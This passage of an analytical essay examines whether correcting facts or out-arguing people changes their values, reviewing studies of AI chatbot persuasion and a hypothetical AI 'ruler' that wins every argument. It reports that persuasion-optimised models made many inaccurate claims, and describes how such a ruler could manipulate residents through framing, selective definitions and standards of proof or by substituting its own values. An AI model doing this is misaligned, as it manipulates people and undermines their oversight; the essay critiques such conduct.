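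Ahlstrom-Vij has two replies to worries about bias. Where researchers disagree about what to include, they can average several reasonable models, and his average gives an effect of 4.7 points. If a critic can name a missing variable, researchers can build a better model. He argues that a critic who can't name one is demanding certainty, which no electoral system can provide, since low turnout or badly drawn districts may distort any result.

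The second reply is fair to a critic who objects only that there might be some unspecified bias. It doesn't help with authoritarian attitudes, which critics can name and researchers can measure, because the dispute is about whether to hold them constant. Averaging the models doesn't resolve that dispute either. Also, nobody can check the estimate by rerunning the referendum with a fully informed public, whereas officials can investigate low turnout or redraw a district.

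### Which facts count as knowledge

The six statements in the British quiz, each true or false, concerned when polling stations close, whether candidates pay a deposit, whether only taxpayers may vote, whether the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation, who sits on parliamentary committees, and how many MPs there are. None was about the European Union. A "fully informed" voter in these studies is one who gets them all right. (In his own paper Ahlstrom-Vij used only four, because two were too easy.)

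Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen use the quiz to gauge general political knowledge, without claiming that anyone needs these facts to vote well. People who know such facts usually know a lot else about politics. Scores on similar tests match interviewers' impressions of how well informed people are, and people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore expects different sets of questions to give similar results.

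This is reasonable evidence that the tests pick out people who follow politics. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen add that information effects are smaller among groups we would expect to be better informed, such as the affluent and the college educated. That is weaker support. Step 3 changes high scorers the least whatever the test measures, so a quiz about wine might well show the same pattern.

Treating the quiz as diagnostic also makes the result harder to interpret. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, Caplan likens the quiz to a "Political IQ" test. If it measures something so general, raising everyone's score doesn't simulate telling people the facts about immigration or trade. Gilens also found that people with excellent general knowledge can still be wrong about the facts that matter to a particular issue.

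Choosing the test questions also involves values. Ahlstrom-Vij considers the objection that the tests ignore what people learn from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. He answers that the model holds income and race constant, so a poor voter's simulated self keeps whatever she has learned from being poor. But the model doesn't give that knowledge to anyone else, so a rich voter's simulated self learns about parliamentary committees and not about hunger. A researcher who thought hunger more relevant to a vote on welfare could reasonably want to correct ignorance of hunger instead.

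Defenders of these estimates reject the charge of elitism. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, denies that the tests have elitist assumptions built into them. He and Allen argue that ordinary elections are the elitist option because privileged people tend to be better informed. Their votes are therefore more likely to express what they really want, and a government that follows the public's stated preferences will serve them best. This would be a serious objection to taking votes at face value if the estimates recovered what poorer voters want. But if the estimates partly reflect the values of poorer people who chose to follow politics, those values could be wrongly attributed to poorer people who didn't, in place of their own.

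### What else changes when people learn

A more direct way to find out what informed people would want is to inform some people. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people receives good information and then reports its opinions. Althaus thinks a few days of this isn't enough, because being informed also means having ways of thinking and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire.

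This may be true, but it undermines the claim that the estimate reveals what people already want. In the immigration example, correcting the voter's one false belief left her aims unchanged. But the simulated voter has different habits of thought and, if Ahlstrom-Vij is right about authoritarianism, may also have grown up with different attitudes. The simulated vote might show what the real voter would have wanted if she had led another life. She could accept that prediction and still ask why it should replace her actual vote.

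Defenders might answer that her attitudes would then rest on a better understanding of politics. That is sometimes plausible, as was Murdoch's idea that people can come to understand cruelty better. But people who follow politics closely also spend time with others who do, and may pick up their tastes and loyalties along with the facts. In the model, all of these changes count as effects of knowledge.

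Ahlstrom-Vij discusses a related worry that informed people are simply more partisan. It draws on the political scientist John Zaller, who found that they are better at rejecting messages that don't fit their ideology. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that this needn't be bad reasoning, since they may be relying on specialists who share their values to work out which policies suit those values. He also accepts that informed people will remain divided, because politics depends on who deserves what, and reasonable people disagree about that.

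### Informed people who still disagree

The method simulates Stevenson's test for a whole population. If support for a policy changes a lot under every reasonable model, some of the dispute probably depended on ignorance. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen draw a similarly modest lesson, warning politicians not to claim that the referendum revealed the "will of the people".

The estimates give no reason to think that the remaining disagreement is error. Between 41% and 48% of the simulated public still vote Leave, depending on the model, even though they count as fully informed. They may be wrong about facts that weren't in the quiz, as may the Remain voters, or they may care more about national self-government than about trade. Calling them mistaken because they are outnumbered would mean treating the majority's values as correct.

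A council that found a large information effect would have good reason to publish the facts and ask residents again, but much less reason to act as though they had already changed their minds. Suppose it told the main-road resident that, according to its model, an informed public would keep the closures by 60% to 40%. Even if that figure were right, she would learn only how other people weigh her street's air against their own quiet, which is what she objects to.

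## Experiments on people who are out-argued on the facts

Statisticians can only estimate how opinions would change if people knew more, but experimenters can correct people's beliefs and then ask for their opinions again. If they measure beliefs and attitudes separately, they can see whether people who lose an argument about the facts also change their minds about what should happen.

### Telling Americans how many immigrants there are

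Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey they put the foreign-born share of the population at 28%, when it was 12%. People with more accurate estimates also tend to view immigration more favourably, so the wrong number may cause some of the hostility to immigration, and correcting it may reduce that hostility.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years. The researchers gave the correct figure to a random selection of respondents, usually by asking whether they had heard a news story about it. Some respondents had to guess first, which made the correction harder to miss. The figure changed what people believed. In one experiment, Sides writes in Good Authority, estimates fell by six points among people who only read the figure and by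 11 points among those who had guessed first.

People's views on immigration did not change accordingly. An earlier draft by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) describes four experiments that asked respondents how many immigrants the country should admit, from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). In 2006, people who received the correction after guessing were 0.24 points more restrictive than people who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the figure were 0.29 points less restrictive. In two experiments in 2010, with 957 and 906 respondents, people who read the figure were 0.23 and 0.04 points more restrictive. These effects are small and differ in direction, so they provide little evidence that the correction persuaded anyone.

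Respondents who had guessed far too high had the most reason to reconsider, but the correction didn't reliably change their attitudes either. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people's estimates may result from their attitudes. Someone who dislikes immigration may give a high number because it fits that dislike.

The number may also never have been anybody's main reason for their view of immigration. Someone who worries about wages can learn that immigrants are 12% of the population, rather than 28%, and worry just as much. Stevenson's union was similarly unmoved by a true but irrelevant fact about past wages. Sides mentions another experiment in which people received a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants assimilate, and became more supportive of immigration. We therefore can't infer much from the failure of one fact about whether facts in general change people's views.

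Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, offer a different explanation, which their subtitle calls "shifting goalposts". People may accept a fact but tighten their standard to compensate. For example, someone who learns that fewer immigrants claim welfare than she had thought might lower the number she considers acceptable, and so oppose immigration as much as before. A researcher who looked only at her final attitude would miss the changes in both her belief and her standard.

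### Fact-checking Donald Trump

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign, reported in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* In the first, about 4,200 people in two samples read a news article. Some versions reported Trump's claims about rising crime, and others added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen for decades. In one sample, Trump supporters rated the change in crime on a scale where 5 meant the largest increase. Their average rating was 4.17 when the article reported Trump's claims without the figures, 3.31 when it included the figures, and 3.62 when it also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting them.

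The figures did not significantly change how favourably Trump's supporters, or Hillary Clinton's, viewed him. In the second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, researchers corrected Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio, and his supporters' beliefs about unemployment there became more accurate. Five days later they were somewhat less likely to say that he had won the debate, but the correction had no measurable effect on their votes.

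These voters weren't necessarily ignoring the facts. Someone can accept that crime has fallen and still prefer Trump because of taxes or abortion. The experiments also can't rule out a small effect. On a five-point scale, Trump supporters who read the fact-check rated him 0.10 points lower in one sample and 0.21 lower in the other. The margin of error in the second allows for a fall of nearly half a point.

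The fact-check did change Trump supporters' attitude to the article. They thought it less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check, even though their own beliefs had moved towards what the fact-check said.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

A fact-check is usually a few sentences that address one claim. A chatbot can answer each person's own reasons and draw on far more information than most people have, so talking with one is closer to being out-argued than reading a fact-check is.

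In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and to rate their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points more in another. The researchers contacted participants in the first study again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to their old beliefs.

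*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. In the corrected archive that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026, with 2,094 participants, the average reduction is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Nyhan and his students, who were outside the team, reproduced the result in two experiments.

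These experiments mainly measure factual beliefs. Costello and colleagues also found changes in what participants intended to do, but intentions can change without a change in values. A woman who stops believing that officials stole an election has lost a reason to protest, even if she cares as much as ever about honest elections.

To find out why the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time. These are the average falls in belief among 1,290 people who talked to GPT-4:

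| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn participants that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. In that version, the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller effects from some of the other changes.

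A second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the conspiracy theory and by 1.4 points after one about something else. A single message tailored to the participant lowered belief by 11.8 points. The 14.6-point fall is close to the results from 2024, but the participants and procedures differed, which makes it hard to compare the models themselves.

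### Debates about policy

Most public decisions depend on values as well as facts, and researchers studying them usually measure agreement with a policy. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

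Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had personal information about the participants, their odds of greater agreement with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without that information. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points. Without the information, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human opponents.

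The researchers first reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had personal information. In an *Author Correction* (2026), they withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that the information helped.

On the topics where opinions were strongest, the estimated advantage over human opponents was a 64.2% increase in the odds, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 14.7% decrease to a 216.1% increase, which is too wide to conclude that strong opinions resist argument.

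*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and covered 707 political issues. The researchers assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models, read a message or join a control group. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, and most then talked with a model that tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

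Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with the control group. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The conspiracy believers in 2024, by contrast, had shown no significant rebound after two months.

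AI companies have since replaced these models, so the figures are not an upper limit on what a chatbot can do. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add only 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

Conversations may also change voters' preferences where fact-checks of a candidate did not. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites experiments in which talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements usually do. An advocate can choose to focus on whichever consideration the voter cares about, while a fact-checker has to address whatever the candidate said.

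### More facts and more falsehoods

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use different strategies. The most persuasive was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

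Across the experiments, the researchers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when they pushed models to be persuasive. When told to persuade with information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

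The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models that try to say a great deal probably just make more mistakes. Still, few participants could have checked 22 claims during the conversation, so a person who lost an argument to one of these models wasn't necessarily wrong about the facts.

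The results on moral persuasion are less informative. Moral reframing presents a policy as serving values the listener already holds, for example by telling a patriotic listener that clean energy is patriotic. It persuaded people less than the plain instruction did. But because moral reframing appeals to existing values, we can't tell from this result whether a model could change those values by arguing about them directly.

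### What a move on the scale could mean

A person whose agreement with a policy drops from 70 to 50 on a rating scale may have changed her belief about what the policy will do, or how much one of its consequences matters to her. She may also have changed neither, and lowered her rating because the speaker was fluent and seemed to know best.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) provides a convenient example. Researchers had chatbots from four companies argue against raising the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, then measured participants' attitudes to the increase. Suppose a participant expects the increase to give 100 workers in her town a pay rise and to cost 10 others their jobs. She thinks that one lost job is as bad as five pay rises are good, so for her the policy scores 100 − (5 × 10) = 50, and she supports it.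 A conversation could turn her against it in several ways:

| What changes | Jobs she expects to go | Pay rises that offset one lost job | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 50 | Support |
| Her belief | 25 | 5 | −25 | Oppose |
| Her weight | 10 | 12 | −20 | Oppose |
| Neither, but she defers | 10 | 5 | 50 | Oppose |

Someone who saw only her answers could not tell the last three cases apart. If her belief has changed, she has lost a factual argument but kept her values. If she now weighs the considerations differently, the conversation has altered what she cares about. If she has deferred, she still has her old reasons for supporting the increase and might go back to doing so once the chatbot is gone.

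The conspiracy experiments give some evidence about deference to AI. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but in a combined analysis of three experiments, even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average changed their beliefs by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that they work even though people know they are talking to an AI.

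This makes it unlikely that people simply defer to machines. They might still defer to anyone who sounds very well informed, as a speaker who produces 22 facts does. Facts may therefore matter in these experiments because people weigh the evidence, or because they take the amount of evidence as a sign that they should believe the speaker.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

To separate these explanations, researchers could ask each participant, before and after the conversation, how many jobs she expects the increase to eliminate. They would also ask her, "Suppose you knew for certain that 100 people would get a pay rise. How many lost jobs would be too many?" Someone who thinks one lost job offsets five pay rises should stop supporting the increase at 20 lost jobs, and someone who thinks it offsets 12 should stop at just over eight. The second question applies Stevenson's test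 to one person at a time, because it fixes the facts and leaves only her priorities to vary.

The researchers would then randomly assign participants to different conversations. One chatbot would argue only about how many jobs the increase would eliminate. Another would accept each participant's own forecast and argue only about how much a lost job should count. A third would confidently recommend opposing the increase without giving reasons, and a control group would talk about something else. If the factual chatbot changed participants' forecasts and their support for the increase but not their limits on lost jobs, it would have changed their policy views without changing their values. If their limits changed too, the factual argument would also have affected their values. If the chatbot that gave no reasons changed support nearly as much as the others, much of the effect would be due to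 deference.

A month later, the researchers could ask about another policy with a similar trade-off, such as compulsory sick pay that would also eliminate some jobs. Participants who now give more weight to lost jobs should have become less keen on sick pay too, while those who changed only their forecast for the minimum wage would not have that reason to change their minds.

These questions would also show when someone changes their standard after being persuaded on the facts. Suppose a chatbot persuades an opponent of the increase that it will eliminate only three jobs, and he then says that even two would be too many. He still opposes the increase, but he has changed both his estimate of the job losses and the number he would accept.

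The design has weaknesses. Someone who has turned against the increase may adjust her forecast afterwards to make her answers consistent, much as people may inflate their estimates of the number of immigrants to fit their attitudes. Researchers could reduce this problem by putting the questions in a random order and asking some participants only one of them. Many people may also have no settled view about how many pay rises offset a lost job, and make one up when asked.

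Keeping facts out of the moral chatbot's arguments would also be hard. To persuade someone that losing a job is worse than she thinks, the chatbot would naturally describe what unemployment does to people's health and marriages. Those are factual claims, but they bear on how much a lost job should count. The researchers would have to decide whether someone who accepted them had changed a belief, a weight or both. The same difficulty arose with the question of how much harm the care-home move did.

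### Whether factual argument moves values

Existing experiments show that factual argument can reduce disagreement about policies, at least for a while. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, people who initially disagreed moved by 26.5 points on average. Someone who moved that far from 20 would end at 46.5, still slightly against the policy.

None of this lets us estimate how far values moved. Changed beliefs alone could account for all 26.5 points, since people who disagree about a policy often disagree about its effects too. Changed weights or deference could also account for a large part. The explanation probably varies across the 707 issues, and the average hides any difference between disputes that depend mostly on forecasts and those that depend mostly on priorities.

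The correction experiments don't show that facts can't change values either. Hopkins and colleagues changed one belief that may not have mattered much to anyone, and Nyhan and colleagues corrected one claim by a candidate whom people supported for many reasons. To learn whether losing a factual argument changes people's values, researchers would have to correct the beliefs that a policy view depends on, then ask people what they would want under a fixed set of facts.

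## Whether a ruler that wins every argument could turn value disputes into factual ones

In the persuasion experiments, people argued with a chatbot for a few minutes and then went home with whatever opinion they liked. Now imagine that the better arguer governs them. This ruler is a superior reasoner, perhaps an advanced AI system, that can also carry out what it decides. If every dispute about values comes down to the facts, its challengers can expect to lose them all, and there is no point in objecting to its values. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

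1. Every value challenge uses words that have factual conditions, or rests on factual assumptions.
2. The ruler is better than any challenger on every factual question.
3. A challenger who loses the factual question loses the challenge.
4. So the ruler wins every challenge.

### Where the argument fails

Value challenges clearly depend on certain facts being true. The daughter who called the care-home move cruel would have been wrong if the two friends had asked to live apart. Someone who says only "this plan is wrong" still assumes that the plan will do roughly what the ruler has announced.

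But no single reading of "rests on factual assumptions" makes both premises true. If it means that a challenge rests partly on factual assumptions, the first premise is true, but a challenger can lose the factual question and keep the rest of her challenge. If it means that a challenge rests on nothing else, losing the factual question would defeat the challenge, but the first premise is false. The boy in Stevenson's example, for instance, agreed with his mother about the dangers of football and still wanted to play.

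A ruler can also be better than every challenger on a question and still be wrong about it. If its case depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is false (1 − 0.99²⁰). The challengers may never find the error, and the ruler will probably win the argument anyway, as chatbots did while making many inaccurate claims. Challengers also know things that nobody has recorded, such as which neighbour comes in every morning to help with the stairs. Even if we grant the ruler every fact, the conclusion doesn't follow.

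The ruler therefore can't turn value disputes into factual ones just by being right about the facts. It may still win them if its challengers don't notice that it has answered a different question. Sometimes it ought to win, because the facts do refute the challenge.

### When a factual answer is enough

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred wanted the diamond, and he would choose box B if he knew the diamond was there.

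If Fred complains that it is unfair to give him box B, we can answer him by looking inside the boxes. In this kind of reply, which we can call legitimate recasting, the ruler restates a challenge as a factual question whose answer settles the matter by the challenger's own values. In substitution, the ruler answers a factual question but then replaces the challenger's evaluation with its own.

People can even be wrong about what their own values require. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, discusses Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he thinks it would break his fast, although under religious doctrine it would not. Ivanković replies that a better-informed person can correct the patient only because he has tied his values to an outside authority. If he decided for himself what fasting requires,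 no scholar could show him he was mistaken.

The ruler should be able to name the false belief and explain how the challenge depends on it, to show that it is recasting the challenge legitimately. The best evidence is that the challenger drops her objection when she learns the truth. This test isn't conclusive, since she may only be deferring to a fluent speaker, and a stubborn person may keep an objection that has lost its basis. But Yudkowsky thinks that when one human being tells another "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that should normally settle the matter, because people predict one another's considered wishes badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them.

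### A road, 500 years of life and 200 homes

Let the ruler plan a relief road that would take lorries out of a city centre. Cleaner air would give 10,000 people an extra 0.05 years of life each, or about 18 days. That makes 500 years in all. The road would also take the homes of 200 people. If losing a home counts for as much as losing *w* years of life, then:

score = 500 − 200w

The plan breaks even when *w* is 2.5.

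| Weight of losing a home (life-years) | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 − 200 = 300 | Build |
| 2.5 | 500 − 500 = 0 | Either |
| 4 | 500 − 800 = −300 | Don't build |

The ruler can prove both figures, the 500 years of life and the 200 homes. By dividing one by the other, it can also prove that the decision depends on whether losing a home is worse than losing 2.5 years of life. But it can't prove that losing a home isn't worse. A resident who says "my home is worth more than that" isn't disputing any of the ruler's forecasts.

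The ruler could try to measure how much people value their homes by asking how much life they would give up to keep them. Suppose the average answer is two years across the city and six years along the route. Both figures are facts, but the ruler still has to decide whose answers should count. The ruler might say that everyone's should count equally, which is a respectable principle, but it is a moral one that the survey can't establish.

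The total of 500 years also involves a value judgment, because nobody in the city gains 500 years. A resident may accept the multiplication but deny that any number of people gaining 18 days each could justify taking somebody's home. She objects to adding up small benefits to different people and weighing the total against a large loss to one person.

### How the ruler could recast the objection

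The ruler could start with the definition of "losing a home". Imagine that it can find comparable housing for 150 of the 200 and some kind of housing for another 30. It could then truthfully report any of these figures:

| What counts as losing a home | People | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| Having nowhere to live six months later | 20 | 25 |
| Having nowhere comparable to live | 50 | 10 |
| Having to leave one's house | 200 | 2.5 |
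| Having to leave, or losing most of one's neighbours | 500 | 1 |

If the ruler picks the second definition, the plan looks much better, because few people think that losing a home is as bad as losing ten years of life. But that definition leaves out 150 people. Suppose a resident thinks that a move to worse housing counts for six years and a move to comparable housing for two. The total loss is (50 × 6) + (150 × 2) = 600, which exceeds 500, so she opposes the road. The ruler's definition reduces the loss to 300 by giving the 150 moves to comparable housing a weight of zero, though the ruler never argued that those moves don't matter.

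Her side can do the same thing in reverse. If campaigners adopt the broadest definition and count all 500 people at four years each, they treat someone who has lost her neighbours as though she had lost her house. Both sides should instead list the different losses separately and give each its own weight. It then hardly matters which of them is called "losing a home".

A ruler could also set the standard of proof in its own favour. Residents may fear that forced moves shorten lives. If there is a 0.3 chance that this move would cost the 200 people an average of one year of life each, the expected loss is 60 years. A ruler that ignores any harm that is less likely than not would count this loss as zero. Someone who gives a home a weight of 2.3 would then support the road, since 500 − 460 = 40. If she counts the expected loss, she should oppose it, since 440 − 460 = −20. The ruler has described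 the evidence correctly in both cases, but the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as in the dioxin dispute.

The ruler could also choose a convenient measure. A year after the move, it might ask the 200 people how happy they are and find that they are as happy as before. That would rightly reassure anyone who had feared lasting misery, but it wouldn't show that the move was justified, because people often get used to things that others had no right to do to them. The ruler could choose convenient wording too. "Five hundred years of life" and "18 days each" describe the same benefit, but people may respond to them differently. Ivanković draws on Jamie Kelly's work on framing effects, in which people make different decisions when the same problem is described in equivalent ways, so a ruler that knows which description will win support can mislead people without making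 a false statement.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that the problem of measurement gets worse as the gap in ability grows. To check whether the ruler governs well, people need measures of how well things are going. To check the measures, they need to understand how each one relates to what they care about, and the ruler may be the only one that fully understands this. This is a difficulty for a measure of financial stability, for example. It is less serious for the road, since residents can see that a happiness survey leaves something out even if they couldn't design a better one.

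### "You would agree if you knew what I know"

The most ambitious way to recast a value challenge as a factual one is to make a prediction about the challenger. The ruler tells a resident that if she understood everything it does, she would give her home a weight of 1. Defenders of simulated informed opinion use surveys and quiz scores to make a similar claim about whole populations. A superior reasoner might know the resident well enough to make the prediction about her individually.

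Yudkowsky proposed something like this as a goal for an extremely powerful AI. He called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together", and it would act where those wishes agreed. The proposal is an attempt to stop programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else. Yudkowsky distinguishes predictions by their distance from the person's present views, and the resident shows why this matters:

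- The ruler tells her that her new flat would be on her daughter's street. She didn't know this and changes her mind at once. The distance is short, and her case is like Fred's.
- It tells her that after years of study and argument she would come to find her attachment to the house childish. The distance is medium. She might look back and agree, but at present she doesn't.
- It tells her that a far more intelligent version of her would support the road for reasons she couldn't begin to follow. The distance is long.

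Yudkowsky doesn't think that predictions over long distances should count for as much as predictions over short ones. He suggests that an AI should be slow to act on a distant "yes" and quick to listen to a distant "no". If our unimaginably wise future selves would put a huge value on cheesecake, he says, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Taking 200 homes is drastic and hard to undo, so by this standard the ruler would need very wide agreement among the extrapolated wishes. He also says that a strong preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak one of 60%. (He had second thoughts, within the same essay, about whether to build such rules in from the start.)

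A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI should leave the matter alone. If nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction but tastes in pizza toppings would still differ, it should prevent extinction and let people choose their own toppings. With the road, however, a ruler can't escape the conflict between the 200 and the 10,000 by doing nothing, because the 10,000 would then breathe dirtier air.

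Yudkowsky's rule that Fred's refusal settles the matter applies to people dealing with one another, and he doesn't extend it to a superintelligence. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie granting him a disastrous wish that he insists on after hearing the warnings. Yudkowsky may be right about disasters. But his reasons for the rule were that people predict badly and like to meddle, and the resident can't check that the ruler is free of both faults, even though it could no doubt assure her very persuasively that it is.

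The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more basic doubt, about the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. The view attracted him, but he came to think it couldn't provide the authoritative standard he had hoped for. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which it can only compare to happiness or abstract jazz, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being sees something precious that he has missed or has become an alien with his name.

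But the ruler must choose how to idealise her, and she might end up with different values depending on which books she read first. Some people would become egoists after reading a particular novel that contained no false statements, and nobody can tell from the facts alone whether their values had improved or got worse. Full information doesn't resolve conflicts between values either. If she cares about both her home and her neighbours' lungs and doesn't know how to balance them, she could learn everything about both and still not know. Even Arbital concedes that terms like "know more" seem value-laden. So "you would agree" becomes a factual claim only after someone has chosen a procedure for idealising people, and that choice can be challenged on the basis of values.

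Supporters of Yudkowsky's proposal can reply that each person's own wishes should determine the procedure for improving their values, as he intended. This helps when those wishes are clear, but Carlsmith answers that people may be as divided about how to improve their values as about the values themselves. A person's approval afterward wouldn't show that the process was good, because successful brainwashing would also leave its victim pleased with the result.

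We have a further reason for suspicion if the ruler would also do the persuading. Suppose it correctly predicts that after a week of conversation, a resident would give her home a weight of 1. If it could equally well have talked her up to 4, the prediction shows how persuasive the ruler is, not what she values. Challengers could therefore ask for trials in which the ruler, or a system as capable, argues the other way. Even this test is imperfect, as Carlsmith says of a similar one. People grow attached to the town they happen to grow up in, and we don't usually dismiss that attachment just because they would have loved a different town had they grown up there.

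### If the ruler knows what is right

So far the ruler has known only ordinary facts, about air and houses and what people would say. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can object that the ruler might know moral facts too. If there is a true answer to how much a home should count, a superior reasoner may know it better than the residents do. When people regarded slavery as normal, an adviser who understood more than everyone else would have been right to reject the prevailing weights, however many people defended them. Yudkowsky asks which of our own practices will look as bad to our descendants.

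This is a serious possibility, and the case against the original argument doesn't exclude it. But realists must also assume that the ruler is better on moral questions, which doesn't follow from its being better at predicting traffic and disease. By Hume's logical point, which a realist can accept, the ruler would have to use a moral premise somewhere. If it has good grounds for that premise, it should state them. It would then be answering the residents' challenge about values with reasons about values, and the number of life-years would be only part of its answer.

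The residents would still have to judge whether the ruler had moral knowledge. They can check its forecasts against what happens, and if it has been right about air quality a hundred times, they have good reason to trust it about air quality. But no later observation would show that it had given homes the right weight, so even a perfect forecasting record is little evidence that it weighs values correctly. They also can't rely on how convincing it sounds. If developers trained it partly by rewarding arguments that impressed human judges, it would have learned to sound convincing whether or not its conclusions were true.

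Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, reports the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that there is no test of moral competence that everyone could accept, though he doesn't claim that everyone is equally good at moral reasoning. A ruler could design a test, but the ruler's challengers would disagree with the marking scheme for the same reasons that they disagree with the ruler. A realist may correctly answer that a truth doesn't depend on our having a test for it, but people who must decide whether to obey also need some way of recognising the truth.

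### Whether being right gives the ruler authority

David Estlund, another American political philosopher, argues that even real moral knowledge would not give the ruler a right to be obeyed. According to Rost, Estlund calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the "expert/boss fallacy". A friend may know better than you whom you should marry, but that doesn't give her the power to choose for you. In Estlund's view, a claim to political authority has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably refuse to accept that a particular group of experts should rule them.

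The strongest reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act better on reasons they already have. Most of us accept a doctor's authority on roughly these grounds. If the ruler would help the city in this way, refusing its authority could look like mere pride, and people might die as a result. But Rost notes that Raz's account also requires people to be able to assess the authority's record. They could do this for the ruler's predictions, but for its weights they again have no independent results to compare.

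Christiano instead proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society and experts work out how to achieve them. As Ivanković quotes him, the citizens' share includes "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values", so the 2.5 would be theirs to set. The ruler could tell them that the choice depends on this number and what would follow from each answer, and then wait for them to decide.

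In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) writes that people disagree deeply about justice and tend to see it in ways that suit their own interests. Since this is true of everyone, people who have no say in a decision have good reason to suspect that their interests have counted for less. A vote lets them see that others are treating them as equals even when they lose, so his case for voting doesn't depend on citizens choosing well. He therefore rejects the idea that an autocrat who produced just outcomes would do just as well, and says that any standard for picking the most competent people would itself be partisan.

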